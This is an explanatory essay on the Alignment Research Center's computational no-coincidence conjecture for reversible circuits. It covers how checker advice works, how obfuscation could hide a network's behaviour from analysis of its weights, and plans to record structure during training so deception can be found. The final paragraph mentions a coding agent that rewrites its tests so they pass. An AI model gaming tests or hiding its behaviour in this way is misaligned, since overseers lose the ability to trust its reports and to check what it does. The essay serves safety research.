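An inverse theorem for computation would guarantee that any program that behaves very differently from a random one has identifiable structure. The no-coincidence principle is the hope that something like this is true. Gowers stated it informally for mathematics, saying that if something looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, 13 of the primes below 100 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, but only 11 leave a remainder of 1, and remainder 3 is usually ahead at higher limits too. The reason is that the count that balances between the two remainders includes the squares of the odd primes as well as the primes. Those squares all leave a remainder of 1, so slightly fewer primes do.

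A reason in this sense need not be a proof. The presumed randomness of the primes gave mathematicians a short heuristic reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis long before its proof. By contrast, Alpöge's attempt to make the machine proof readable ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states the formal version for reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit takes and returns 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

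If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each of the 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros would have a chance of 1/2ⁿ of giving such an output. The probability that none does is therefore about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, we would expect about a million such outputs, and the probability of getting none is about 10^(−455,000). ARC's suggested recipe for random circuits of this size uses 400 layers of 20 gates, which allows at most about 10^70,000 different circuits, so we wouldn't expect even one of them to have the property by luck. Some circuits, such as the one that flips every bit, do have it for an obvious reason.

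The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice and either accepts or rejects. For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

The checker may accept a circuit that lacks the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. Knowing only this raises the estimated chance of the property from e^(−2ⁿ) to 1/e, or about 37%, so the checker should accept it as a possible reason for the property. If the conjecture required the checker to reject every circuit without the property, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which roughly means that whenever no input makes a circuit do something, that fact has a short proof. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP.

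Hilton explains why the property has to be so improbable. With 10 bits we can describe about 1,000 events. If each has a 1% chance, about ten will happen, and we shouldn't look for a reason behind each one. The principle applies only when coincidences happen much more often than we would expect from choosing among so many possible events.

ARC researcher Eric Neyman reports that, in experiments, small circuits with the property had very obvious structure. This is encouraging, but small circuits have little room for structure that is hard to see. The March 2025 post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* gives some reason for doubt. It proves that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions in which the 99% is replaced by a share arbitrarily close to the highest possible. Its author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false. But the stronger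 versions are less implausible than they may seem, because the checker's running time may grow very quickly as the permitted share of mistakes shrinks.

The conjecture seems unlikely to be proved or disproved. Disproving it would also prove that P ≠ NP, a major open problem in computer science. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the conjecture can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because they probably can't rule out a circuit that has the property by chance.

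An inverse theorem, such as the one for Gowers norms, specifies the structured class, whereas the conjecture is only that some checker exists. The checker's advice might not describe the circuit's structure in any natural way, and people might not be able to find it.

### Programs that hide how they work

Cryptographers have studied a case in which finding the structure should be infeasible. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program without changing what it computes. If two programs of the same size compute the same function by different methods, no fast test can tell which one the obfuscator started from. ARC notes that most cryptographers believe such obfuscators exist.

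For example, one network might add hours on a clock using waves, while another of the same size looks up every answer in a table. If someone obfuscated both, no feasible analysis of the resulting programs could tell which one used waves and which used the table. So in theory, a network could contain behaviour that nobody could feasibly detect from its weights.

This doesn't contradict the no-coincidence principle. The advice for an obfuscated program could consist of the original program, an explanation of how it works, and the obfuscator's random choices. A checker could rerun the obfuscator with those choices and confirm that it produces the obfuscated program. The advice exists and is easy to verify, but someone who has only the obfuscated program can't recover it.

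Obfuscation is a worst case, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything like it. Researchers were able to find the waves in real networks that add numbers. However, obfuscation does rule out a method that works on every possible set of weights, including deliberately scrambled ones.

### Recording structure during training

ARC's plan to record structure during training is meant to avoid this limit. Whenever the network learns a fact, the same fact would go into the advice. This is like keeping the original program instead of trying to reconstruct it from the obfuscated one. Suppose a model discovers that a certain chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer. An estimate of how much harm the model might do needs to account for that fact, even if no human knows it.

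Saving the training program and its random seed wouldn't be enough, because rerunning it would only produce the same unexplained network. Using AlphaZero as an example, ARC suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, starting with a short, slow one, with each later program longer and faster. The longer programs would contain structure that the short one leaves implicit. ARC thinks this series may be closely related to a record of training, but doesn't yet understand the connection.

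The record would have to begin when training does. If a developer starts from a model that someone trained without keeping a record, the structure from that training is available only in the finished weights, and the developer might have to train a new model from scratch.

Even with a complete record, we would still have to decide what an explanation should contain. A language model that completes "The capital of Mongolia is" with "Ulaanbaatar" has learned a fact about the world, and no analysis of its weights will find a deeper reason. An explanation of the model has to include such facts without explaining them. But if it also includes "the model behaves well when asked to" without explaining it, it is useless for safety. Nobody has a rule for deciding which facts can be left unexplained.

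Rewarding short explanations, as surprise accounting does, could also misdirect the search. Suppose a model has learned, as two separate facts, that the highest tides come at full moon and that they come at new moon. A theory of gravity would explain both, but the model hasn't learned that theory, and working it out could take more compute than training the model did. The search might use up its compute on physics before it found anything related to deception.

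One response is to limit the explanation to what the model itself knows. This requires defining what a network knows, which is hard even for the 32-weight network that finds the second largest of three numbers. Another response is to start with a slow but reliable program that recognises catastrophic actions, and explain only why the model's actions don't trigger it. This leaves less to explain, but researchers would still need a way to trace the program's outputs back to the relevant parts of the model.

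It is hard to avoid explaining behavior in terms of goals, but risky to accept those explanations. Most people expect to find bread in the shops tomorrow because bakers want to sell it and know how to make it, and they never check the details. In the same way, we can say that a coding agent's software passes its tests because the agent is trying to make them pass and is good at its job. That explanation is short and predicts the result correctly, but it applies equally to an agent that fixes the software and one that rewrites the tests.
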